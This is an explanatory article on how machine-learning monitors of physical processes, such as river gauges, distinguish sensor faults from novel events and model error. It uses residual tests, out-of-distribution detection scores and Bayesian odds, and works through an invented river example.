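# How a machine-learning monitoring system should interpret readings that contradict its model, and report its confidence

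## Why a reading can contradict a monitoring system's model

A monitoring system, or monitor, is a program that follows a physical process through sensors and reports when the process seems to deviate from what is expected. Flood agencies run monitors on rivers, water companies on pumping stations, and manufacturers on production lines. For each reading, the monitor predicts what the value should have been, compares the two and reports the result. Sometimes the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The sensor may have broken, the process may have behaved in a new way, or the prediction may have been wrong from the start, and the gap alone is not enough to determine which.

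### The parts of a monitor

Many river gauges stand over a stilling well, a shaft connected to the river by pipes. The water inside rises and falls with the river but without its turbulence. A float on a steel tape, or a radar or ultrasonic beam, measures the height of that water (Hackaday, *Remotely Interesting Stream Gages*, 2025). The gauge then sends the measurement over a link to the monitor's software.

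The monitoring system compares each reading with its *model*, a learned or programmed account of what its sensors should read. Engineers can write a model from physical first principles, or an algorithm can learn one from past sensor readings, called *training data*, as in *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019). A river model, for example, might use the last day's rain and the level at an upstream gauge to predict the next hour's level, with a margin of error.

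The *residual* is the difference between a reading and the model's prediction of it. According to the same 2019 paper, residuals are ideally large when a sensor is faulty and small when it is not. In practice, a working sensor also produces a large residual if the prediction is bad, and a sensor stuck at an ordinary value can produce small residuals for weeks.

Some monitors give only a yes-or-no output. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) formally defines a monitor as a process that outputs 0 while the observations so far are consistent with the model, and 1 to raise an alarm. The designer picks a small number α and requires that the probability of ever raising a false alarm be at most α. An alarm is false only if the observations come from a process that the model allows. An alarm set off by a broken sensor therefore counts as correct, because the sensor's output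 does not fit the model. The alarm signals a misfit but does not identify its cause.

The *operator* is the person who receives the system's reports and decides what to do. In England, duty officers use gauge data to issue flood alerts and flood warnings to the public (Defra, *Turning river level data into meaningful content*, 2019). Operators may also change the software's output, as when trained forecasters adjust the computed river levels before a warning goes out (flood service, *How we measure river sea groundwater levels*).

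To help an operator judge how far to trust a report, the system attaches a *stated confidence*, the probability it assigns to a claim, such as a 90% probability that a sensor is faulty. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often such claims prove true. If about ninety of a hundred claims reported at 90% turn out to be right, the system is well calibrated at that level. A single false claim doesn't show whether it is. Calibration can decay after engineers put a model into service, and *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a method of monitoring for this. Checking calibration is often slow because people must first find out which claims were true. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of how people monitor machine-learning systems, lists delayed or partial feedback among the common difficulties. A system may report 90% confidence for months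 before anyone has checked enough sensors to know whether that figure is accurate.

### A river gauge as the running example

In this invented example, the model predicts a level of 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, but the gauge reads 6.0 m. The highest level in the training data is 4.1 m.

The residual is 4.0 m, or 20 standard deviations. If the model's errors followed a normal distribution, about 95% of readings would fall within 0.4 m of the prediction, and this one is ten times that far away. It is also 1.9 m above the highest reading in the model's training data.

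Real river gauges record extreme water levels and also develop faults. The English flood service's page for one station, *Twin level at Bourton Grounds*, lists 0.73 m as the top of the normal range and 2.45 m, more than three times as high, as the highest recorded level. The page has also carried a notice that the station was offline because of an equipment fault.

### Three explanations of a misfit

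Suppose a refrigerator has a thermometer and a program that has learned from a year of readings to expect about 4 °C. One evening the thermometer reads 11 °C.

A failing battery may be making the thermometer read high while the food stays cold. This is a *sensor fault*, a reading that is wrong because the instrument, its link or its processing failed. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) simulates four of the many kinds of fault: noise well above the sensor's specification, a power failure that turns every reading to zero, an offset proportional to the true value, and a drift that raises the reading until it hits its maximum. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in spatio-temporal stream network sensor data* (2024) reports that water-level sensors in Australia's Herbert River were susceptible to electrical interference, often because of poor grounding. Here, sensor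 faults also include numbers corrupted on their way from the instrument to the software, although some engineers classify these separately.

Or the refrigerator really is at 11 °C because the power has failed for the first time since the program began collecting data. This is a *novel event*, a real condition of a kind that the training data doesn't include.

The third possibility is *model error*, a wrong expectation about ordinary conditions. Suppose the thermometer is working and nothing new has happened. Somebody has just loaded a week's shopping, as happens every Saturday. The training data contain about fifty such Saturdays, but the program predicts from the hour of the day alone, so it averages them with the other days.

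River models can be wrong for many reasons. Hydrologists convert water level into flow using a rating curve, which they establish separately for each station, and EPA Ireland's *River levels* warns that summer weeds can choke a channel and change the curve completely. Natural Resources Wales' *River levels online help* lists sluices opening and closing, hydropower generation, tides, and debris in culverts as ordinary reasons for a sudden rise or fall. A model that predicts level from rainfall alone will be wrong whenever somebody opens a sluice. The survey of monitoring practice calls one version of this problem concept drift, in which the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts has changed since training.

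The distinction between a novel event and a model error is partly a matter of convention. When a flood scours out a river bed in a way not found in the record, the change is at first a novel event. A year later, the new bed is the river's ordinary condition, and a model that nobody has revised is wrong about it.

### Why 6.0 m fits all three

The residual is the sum of two gaps:

residual = (reading − true level) + (true level − prediction)

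In the river example the left side is 4.0 m, and the monitor receives only this sum of the two gaps. A sensor fault could account for all of it, if the river stands at 2.0 m and interference on the cable adds 4.0 m. Or the first gap could be zero and the river could really stand at 6.0 m. The cause could then be a novel event, such as a landslide that has blocked the channel downstream and backed up the water, or model error, if heavy rain coincided with a release from a sluice and the model doesn't account for sluices. Both gaps could also contribute, for example if the sensor reads 1.5 m too high and the river is 2.5 m above its predicted level.

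Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves the central part of this for a whole stream of readings, not just one. When the link is healthy, each reading is the sum of the true quantity, the instrument's bias (its constant error) and random noise. If the true quantity jumps by some amount *a* while the bias stays constant, the readings after the jump are the same as if the bias had jumped by *a* while the true quantity stayed constant, with the same noise. No test on those readings alone can separate the two cases better than chance, however long it runs.

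Knowledge from outside the stream can help. If engineers know how fast the real quantity can change, a faster jump must come from the instrument. The river example doesn't specify how fast the reading climbed. This test also misses slow errors. In simulated data, Klymenko's rule detected 207 cases of gradual sensor drift using a single sensor, but attributed 2 to the instrument and 176 to a change in the process. Klymenko designed and injected these faults, so the proportions may not carry over to a real plant, but the proof predicts this failure.

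A monitor that combines many sensors into one score can still have trouble telling a faulty sensor from a real change. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) simulated a leak in a water network and, separately, a biased sensor in the same network. Hotelling's T², a standard measure of how far a set of readings lies from its usual pattern, had similar values in both cases. The deviation was spread differently across the sensors, but the single score does not show this.

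Philosophers of science call the general problem holist underdetermination and associate it with Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction leaves open which belief to give up. The prediction that the gauge will read about 2.0 m rests on the assumptions that the float moves freely, the link delivers the right number, the channel has its usual shape, and the learned relation between rain and level is right. The reading of 6.0 m is strong evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it does not show which.

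### What each explanation calls for

If the sensor is faulty, it needs maintenance, and nobody should act on its readings until it is fixed. If the river has really risen, people need to issue warnings, adjust sluices and perhaps evacuate the area. If the model is wrong, it needs revision, because readings from a new sensor would contradict it too.

Model error can also be urgent. In the version with the sluice, the water is at 6.0 m and people downstream are in danger whether or not the model should have predicted it. The operator's first question is therefore whether the level is real. Whether this was a new kind of event matters more for later questions, such as how long the water will stay high and whether the model's other predictions can be trusted at all in the meantime.

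Klymenko lists three consequences of confusing the causes: a technician goes out to a working sensor, operators respond to a change that never happened, or someone discards a true event. A system can easily discard true events as a matter of routine if it treats all abnormal data as faulty. Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks*, tested two common fault-detection techniques that make this assumption, using data from soil sensors around turtle nests in Maryland. Rain raises soil moisture sharply within minutes, and the detectors classed up to 45% of the measurements taken during rain as faults. Many of these errors fell in the first half hour of a storm, which interested the scientists most. When the team loosened the settings enough to keep the rain data, the detectors missed most of the actual faults. The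 data date from 2007 and better detectors exist, but the trade-off also arises because a storm's first readings can look just like a fault.

Buchhorn, Mengersen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design for Sampling Anomalous Spatio-Temporal Data*, consider it essential to distinguish sensor malfunctions from extreme events in river networks, because lives and property depend on it.

### Rare events and novel events

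An extreme reading can come from a familiar kind of event. Suppose the training data contain thirty rain floods, the highest at 4.1 m, and the river now reaches 6.0 m after the heaviest rain in a century. The level is a record, but rain floods are part of a river's ordinary behaviour over a long enough period. If the model assigned this one almost no probability, that is a model error, because it underestimated the chance of extremes. A hydrologist can still use the heights and frequency of the thirty smaller floods to estimate, with wide margins, how often the river should reach 6.0 m.

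If the training data include no landslide that dammed the river, they provide no basis for estimating how often this happens or how the water behaves afterwards. Estimates have to come from other sources, such as a survey of the slopes or the history of other valleys.

A novel event can also produce an ordinary reading. For example, a landslide upstream could hold back the water and leave the gauge at a normal 1.9 m for an hour. Being new in kind is therefore different from being outside the recorded range. An *out-of-distribution input* is one that is new in kind, meaning that it comes from a different source or situation than the training data. Detecting such inputs is a problem in itself, and distance from past readings is only one clue.

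### Bayes' rule in odds form

Since the reading does not identify its cause, a monitor has to weigh the explanations against one another. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, and its most convenient form uses odds, the ratio of one probability to another:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds are the ratio of the *priors* of two explanations, their probabilities before the reading. A *likelihood* is the probability of the reading if a given explanation were true, and the likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one explanation divided by the likelihood under the other.

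Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives a medical example. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the odds of sickness before testing are 1 : 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1. After a positive result, the odds are (1 × 3) : (4 × 1), or 3 : 4. Among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, which is the same ratio. The probability of sickness is 3/7, about 43%, so a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy, even though a positive result is three times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one.

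That last step, from odds to a probability, works because every patient is either sick or healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a general form of the rule that holds for any two rival hypotheses, even if others remain. A monitor can therefore compare "sensor fault" with "novel event" when model error is also possible, but it must consider every explanation before it can state a probability for any one of them.

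Likelihoods also depend on background claims. The encyclopedia's article *Inductive Logic* calls these auxiliary hypotheses, and its examples include claims about how a measuring device produces its results. Estimating "the probability of reading 6.0 m if the sensor is faulty" requires knowing how this type of gauge fails. A jammed float will repeat an old level, while a bad cable might produce almost any reading.

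For the river gauge, this calculation uses the figure of 20 standard deviations only to find how likely the reading would be if the sensor worked, nothing new had happened and the model were right. The result makes it very unlikely that all three are true. To divide the remaining probability among a fault, a novel event and a model error, the system needs a prior and a likelihood for each, and the model's prediction of 2.0 m provides neither.

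## Detecting that an input lies outside what the model learned

A monitor has to establish that an input does not fit its model before it can compare explanations for the misfit. For a single sensor with a numerical prediction, a short calculation is enough. For a camera image or hundreds of channels at once, designers often use scores computed inside a neural network, but researchers disagree about what those scores measure.

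### The residual test

The standard test divides the squared residual by its predicted variance, the square of the standard deviation:

d² = (reading − prediction)² / variance

The variance must include both the model's error and the sensor's ordinary noise. For the river gauge, d² = 4.0² / 0.2² = 400.

If the errors are normal, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A limit of 9 on d² is the same as a limit of three standard deviations, and d² exceeds it in only 0.27% of cases. The chance of 400 or more is about 1 in 10⁸⁸. That figure is unreliable because no gauge has produced enough readings to check the normal curve so far out, but any sensible limit would raise an alarm here.

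The test is reliable only if the variance estimate is accurate. Suppose the standard deviation of the model's errors during storms is actually 0.6 m, three times the value the monitor uses. The reading of 6.0 m is then 6.7 standard deviations from the prediction, which is still extreme. But a routine storm error of 0.7 m would also set off the alarm, because the monitor would calculate it as 3.5 standard deviations when it is really just over one.

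With several sensors, the test has to allow for errors that tend to occur together. Many engineers use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that forecasts the state of a process, corrects the forecast with each new set of readings, and keeps track of how uncertain the forecast is. The differences between the actual and predicted readings form a list of residuals, ν, which engineers call the innovation. The filter also computes the covariance matrix of those residuals, a table of their variances and of how they vary together:

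S = H P Hᵀ + R

Here P is the covariance of the forecast state, H converts a state into the readings it should produce, and R is the covariance of the sensor noise. The test statistic is

d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

This is the same kind of distance as Hotelling's T². If the filter's model is right and the errors are normal, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit on d² is 6.6 for one sensor, 9.2 for two and 23.2 for ten.

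Suppose two gauges stand close together on the same river. Each has a predicted standard deviation of 0.2 m, and their prediction errors have a correlation of 0.9 because unexpected rain raises both readings. If both gauges read 0.3 m above their predictions, d² is about 2.4, well within the limit. If one reads 0.3 m above its prediction and the other 0.3 m below, d² is 45. Each reading is 1.5 standard deviations from its prediction in both cases, so testing each gauge separately would miss the second case.

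### What a loose limit costs

Even a limit of three standard deviations can produce many false alarms in a large network. A thousand sensors read once a minute produce 1,440,000 readings a day. If the errors are normal and independent, about 0.27% of those readings, or 3,900 a day, will exceed the limit even when every sensor is working and every prediction is sound.

The number of false alarms falls quickly as the limit rises, but the monitor also misses more real deviations. The last column below gives the chance that a single reading sets off the alarm when the river gauge has a real deviation of 0.8 m (four standard deviations).

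| Limit (standard deviations) | False alarms a day | Chance of catching a 0.8 m deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,888 | 84% |
| 4 | 91 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 16% |

The average number of false alarms depends only on the errors being normal, but whether they are independent affects how the alarms cluster. When a storm upsets the forecasts for a whole region, hundreds may arrive in the same minute, with few on a quiet day. A common remedy is to wait for two consecutive readings over the limit, which would cut 3,900 false alarms to about ten if the errors were independent. The real reduction is smaller because a river forecast that is wrong at noon is usually still wrong a minute later.

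If ten sensors fail on a given day and each failure raises one alarm, about 1 alarm in 390 is genuine at the three-standard-deviation limit. In *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu address this problem by treating detection as a long series of hypothesis tests. Their algorithm controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, at a level the designer picks. That share is closer to what an operator needs to know than the false-alarm rate per reading.

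### Scores from inside a neural network

The residual test needs a prediction of the reading itself, but a classifier outputs only a label. For example, a neural network might learn to sort pictures from a camera above the river into clear water, muddy water and ice. If an oil slick drifts past, the network still has to assign the picture one of these three labels.

Such a network first turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. From the features it computes one number for each label, the logit, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

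probability of label k = exp(logit k) / sum of exp(logit) over all labels

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and it remains competitive, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). If one picture produces logits of 5, 1 and 0, its score is 0.98. If another produces logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, its score is 0.51. A monitor that flags scores below 0.7 would flag only the second picture. The score measures how clearly one known label beats the others, so a half-frozen river could score low although the training data contain many, and an unfamiliar oil slick could score high.

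The *energy score* uses the overall size of the logits:

energy = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all labels)

Subtracting 4 from each of the logits 5, 1 and 0 gives 1, −3 and −4. The softmax probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits, but the energy rises from −5.0 to −1.0, so the input counts as less familiar. Energy roughly measures the network's combined support for its labels, which softmax discards.

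The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the features. The designer computes the average features of each class in the training data, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ. For a new input with features f, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

distance² = smallest value of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) over all classes

A Mahalanobis distance test shows whether an input's features are unusual for every known class, given how widely the training examples spread in each direction. It uses the same statistic as the Kalman filter's test, but applies it to features instead of residuals.

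*Density models* do not need labels. They learn a probability density p(x) over inputs, which measures how common inputs like x are in the training data. The monitor flags inputs where the density is low.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input comes from a foreign source depends on how likely the input is under that source compared with the familiar one. None of the four scores includes the likelihood under the foreign source, and the training data contain no examples from which to learn it.

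### Early failures and repairs

Researchers knew by 2020 that two of these scores can fail badly. In 2019 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that many networks built from ReLU units give ever higher softmax probabilities as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Far enough out in any direction, a network of these units is a linear function, so the gaps between its logits usually keep growing.

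Suppose a classifier takes the river level in metres and computes logits of twice the level for "flood risk" and the level itself for "normal". It gives flood risk a probability of 88% at 2 m, 99.8% at 6 m, and almost exactly 100% if a broken gauge reports 60 m. If maximum softmax probability is used to measure how familiar an input is, the 60 m reading ranks as the most familiar of the three.

In 2020, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proposed a fix that treats the weights of the network's last layer as uncertain, which lowers its probabilities for inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues tested a version of this and found that the benefit shrinks as the training set grows, because more data reduces the uncertainty about the weights and the network behaves more like the original. Such methods, including ensembles that average several networks, measure uncertainty about which function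 fits the data. More pictures of clear water reduce that uncertainty but give the network no information about oil.

By 2019, several groups had found a different problem with density models, which can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In a well-known case, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that one family of these models fails this way because it relies on correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of the objects in the picture.

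Newer models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator. It detected unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on close-ups of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies even though it had never trained on them.

Even a perfect density model is not always the best way to detect foreign inputs. Li and colleagues consider familiar data that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar data falls off equally on both sides of 0, so a monitor that uses it finds −2 as suspicious as +2. Because the foreign values are mostly positive, treating higher values as more suspicious would separate the groups better. Given one random value from each group, the density ranks the foreign one as more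 suspicious about 86% of the time, and ranking by value does so about 92% of the time. But a designer would need to know which side the foreign values lie on to choose that ranking.

Density also depends on the units of the data. A river's level and its flow carry much the same information, but the least probable level may not correspond to the least probable flow.

Some researchers therefore compare two densities. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that a single density fails and argue that the ratio of two likelihoods is a principled method rather than an ad hoc fix. Using the ratio fits Bayes' rule, but the designer still has to supply the second density, and the ratio will be informative only if that density resembles the foreign inputs that arrive.

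### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier's scores measure uncertainty about labels or distance between features, and that neither is evidence that an input comes from another distribution.

Researchers usually report results as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen foreign input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector more often rates the familiar input as stranger.

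In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to classify small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. They then tried to detect photographs of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance, but the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. A network can tell a cat from a truck by its fur or face, so it does not have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

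The example with three classes of small photographs was easy to construct, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. The team also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. To find out whether the features contained enough information to distinguish familiar images from foreign ones, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both, which a real detector never has. Even this "oracle" couldn't cleanly separate the harder foreign images. Its error was still over 5% for the largest network they tested, and no other way of scoring the same features is likely to do much better.

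Much of the rest of the error came from features irrelevant to the task. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many that don't distinguish the foreign images from the familiar ones. Using the foreign images to select the relevant directions beforehand raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of foreign images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them in advance without knowing what kind of foreign images the system will receive.

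Scores based on the softmax probabilities or logits failed in other ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's probabilities are spread out. These scores distinguished such familiar but ambiguous images from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a network that had learned to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high probability.

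The team also set the limit so that detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many foreign images they accepted. Across 14 networks and three foreign collections, detectors using the maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of the foreign images on average. This is stronger evidence than the dog example that the problem is common, at least for photographs.

The usual remedies also have limits. In one test, training with examples of foreign images improved detection on most collections, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects whose pictures had changed in style or quality. In another test, a network learned the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine", plus an extra class for "anything else" with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

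This suggests that a library of known sensor faults can help a monitor detect similar faults. It offers little assurance that the monitor will detect a fault that looks more like ordinary data than like anything in the library.

### Limits that no score can remove

Some of these failures arise because, for any detector, a foreign source could produce only inputs that the detector accepts, and the detector would miss all of them. For example, a monitor that looks at each reading alone would miss a river gauge stuck at 1.9 m, because 1.9 m is an ordinary level. A check for readings that never change would catch this fault but miss some other one.

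In 2021, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no method of detecting foreign inputs can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that in several settings, such as when familiar and foreign inputs may overlap, an algorithm cannot learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar data. They also gave conditions under which it can.

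Theorems showing that detection can work state such conditions explicitly. A familiar input should lie close to the centre of one class and far from the others, so its distances to the class centres should vary widely. *MahaVar* (2026) uses this variation and proves that it is greater for a familiar input than for a foreign one, provided the foreign input's features don't point too closely towards any class centre. Dogs whose features coincide with those of cats would break that condition.

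Detectors can still be useful, but these results mean that a designer has to say which departures from the training data the monitor should catch, and test it on those.

### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of these detectors mostly cite measured performance. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, report that methods based on Mahalanobis distance are among the most effective for ImageNet-scale detection, but that results vary greatly from one network to another. They trace much of this variation to differences in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the assumption that features are normally distributed. Scaling every vector to the same length largely fixes the problem. If they are right, such detectors' poor record is partly due to a correctable statistical error.

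Other methods use information that the last layer has lost. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that foreign inputs overlap more with familiar ones at the network's final layer than at earlier layers, and added a score based on the path an input takes through all the layers. In 150 of 160 comparisons, combining this score with one version of the Mahalanobis distance reduced the share of foreign inputs that went undetected. Li and colleagues' oracle used only features from near the end of each network, so its remaining error isn't a limit on methods that use earlier layers.

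How well a detector works also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared one architecture but were trained differently. Many detectors worked well only on networks trained with the standard recipe, while those that used richer internal information were less affected by changes in training. A network's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well detectors worked on it. An engineer who replaces a monitor's model with a more accurate one therefore needs to retest the detector.

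A detector can score badly because the test is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar inputs, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

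That error doesn't explain the result with the dogs, since Li and colleagues left dogs out of the training data. Balachandran regards the two papers as complementary and found the same gap between oracle and detector in 19 corrected tests. The oracle, a classifier with access to labelled foreign examples, separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such access matched it.

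Good test results can also mislead. Designers often tune a detector on examples from a foreign collection and then test it on other examples from the same collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a detector can pass this test by learning to recognise that collection. The reported gains disappeared when the test used a collection left out of the tuning.

Most of this evidence concerns photographs, and detection may be less reliable in a monitor that predicts a physical quantity. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that used no out-of-distribution examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5), and the highest mean AUROC among them was 0.531.

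Training on a narrow range of data may be part of the problem. Classifiers tend to discard variation that doesn't help them separate their classes, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) found this loss especially severe in networks trained on a single domain, as a monitor for one river or pumping station usually is. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that discarding this variation also makes networks insensitive to simple geometric structures. If so, a classifier could miss a fault that a person would notice at once, such as regular stripes across a picture.

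The defenders show that these scores often carry useful information, but Li and colleagues show that this can't be assumed for a new kind of input. Testing the scores on the kinds of fault and event a monitor is likely to encounter gives more useful evidence than either finding. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) recommends such testing for language models, because a score that works on one task can reverse on another and give false reassurance.

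A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of foreign inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, its AUROC is about 0.99. But if only one input in 10,000 is foreign, the detector will raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the area under the precision-recall curve is more informative when foreign inputs are rare, because precision is the share of alarms that are real.

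### Monitors in practice

Engineers rarely rely on one kind of check in safety-critical systems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides existing monitors into three types. The first checks whether the system is within its *operational design domain*, the conditions it was designed for. The second checks for inputs unlike the training data. The third checks for inputs outside the *model scope*, where the model isn't accurate enough, whether or not those inputs resemble the training data.

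In the river example, the design documents might limit the model to ice-free water below 5 m. A reading of 6.0 m breaks that rule, which a one-line check can detect without a learned score. If the level reaches 3.0 m after snowmelt and all the training data come from rain floods, the river is within the design limits but the input is out of distribution. The model may still predict the level well if meltwater moves down the channel much as rainwater does. If someone opens a sluice in otherwise ordinary conditions, the input can resemble the training data and the prediction can still be wrong.

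Dario and colleagues draw on earlier work by Guerin and colleagues to conclude that an out-of-distribution alarm is at best a rough proxy for model error. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) makes a related case for evaluating a system on foreign inputs and ordinary mistakes together, since a deployed system encounters both. This partly weakens Li and colleagues' objection, because an operator deciding whether to trust a prediction may care little where the input came from. A score that measures uncertainty about labels can help detect ordinary mistakes even when it misses foreign inputs.

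These methods suit sensor faults better than unfamiliar objects, because a fault often changes the statistics of the whole signal. In *VMEM-φ*, Rana, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested fault detection on recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. They altered real driving recordings to simulate six faults. Their detector learned only from clean recordings and combined three scores based on the network's internal state. The table gives its AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, from a single frame and from a window of 64 frames (about 3.2 seconds).

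| Simulated fault | Single frame | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that are always active | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blank regions | 0.963 | 0.987 |
| Too many or too few events overall | 0.931 | 0.955 |
| Timing errors | 0.863 | 0.886 |
| Bursts of false events | 0.551 | 0.892 |
| Brightening and darkening swapped | 0.545 | 0.568 |

The bursts did by far the most damage. They reduced the score of the system that finds cars and pedestrians from 0.341 to 0.003, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the detector could barely recognise the bursts from one frame. It did much better with three seconds of data, which suggests that a monitor should gather evidence over time when the delay is acceptable. A three-second delay matters little for a river gauge, but a car at motorway speed covers nearly 100 m in that time.

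The detector also missed the swapped signals, but this hardly matters by the standard of model scope, because the swaps reduced the system's performance by only about 4%.

The detector needed the score that tracks how activity is spread across the picture to find blank regions. Without it, the AUROC for those regions fell from 0.987 to 0.478, below chance. Mild faults were much harder to detect than severe ones. With the mildest bursts, the AUROC was 0.556 even over 64 frames. The team simulated every fault in the table, so the results don't establish how the detector would perform on cameras that had failed in service, where several things may go wrong together.

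### What an alarm leaves undecided

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes of a common kind of shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. A camera may produce blurred images, or a program may be written for Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Rain or fog may be heavier than the designers expected. The training data may also be a biased sample, perhaps because some conditions were too dangerous or expensive to record.

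Sensor faults, novel events and model error can all push the same score for unfamiliar inputs over its limit. Blurred images and wrong units are sensor faults, while unprecedented fog is a novel event. A biased training sample leads to model error when it leaves out ordinary conditions.

The river gauge's reading of 6.0 m has a d² of 400 whichever of the three explanations is correct, and a deviation that large would almost always set off the alarm. The likelihood ratio between any two explanations is therefore close to 1 if we know only that the alarm went off, and by Bayes' rule their odds barely change.

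## Estimating the probability of a faulty sensor against that of a new event

To compare the probabilities of a broken gauge, a novel event and a model error, a monitor needs estimates of how often each one happens and what readings each tends to produce. Finding these estimates is most of the difficulty, since applying Bayes' rule to them takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The river gauge with numbers

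The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a gauge develops a fault in 5 of every 10,000 hours, and a faulty gauge is equally likely to read anything on its scale of 0 to 10 m. Suppose also that a novel event that lifts the river above 4 m begins in 1 of every million hours, and that the level is then equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10 m.

The calculation uses a 0.1 m band around 6.0 m because any exact value of a continuous quantity has a probability of zero. A faulty gauge gives a reading in that band 1 time in 100, and a novel event puts the river there 1 time in 60.

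| Explanation | Prior for the hour | Chance of a reading in the band | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| Novel event | 0.000001 | 0.0167 | 0.0000000167 |

The priors favour a fault by 500 to 1, while the reading slightly favours an event, by 5 to 3. The priors far outweigh the reading, so the combined odds are 300 to 1 for a fault. The width of the band doesn't affect this result, because a band of 1 cm would cut the probability of the reading to a tenth under both explanations and leave the ratio the same.

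The monitor can also use the readings that led up to 6.0 m. Suppose the gauge climbed smoothly over forty minutes. If half of all such events produce a smooth rise, but only 1 in 100 faulty gauges that end up near 6.0 m rise smoothly, then a smooth rise is 50 times more likely under a real event than under a fault. The odds of a fault fall from 300:1 to 6:1. If a fault and a real event were the only possible explanations, the probability of a fault would be 6/7, or 86%.

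Raising the prior of a novel event to 1 in 10,000, with everything else unchanged, reverses the conclusion. The reading alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for a fault, but the smooth rise shifts them to about 17 to 1 for the event, a probability of 94%.

With the smooth rise included as evidence, the two explanations are equally likely if the prior probability of a new kind of flood is 6 in a million, or one every 19 years. Someone who expects such a flood in this valley every ten years should therefore lean towards believing the gauge, but should lean towards blaming it if they expect one every thirty. Few people could defend either estimate, and a second gauge nearby would often help more in deciding between the explanations than a better estimate of the prior.

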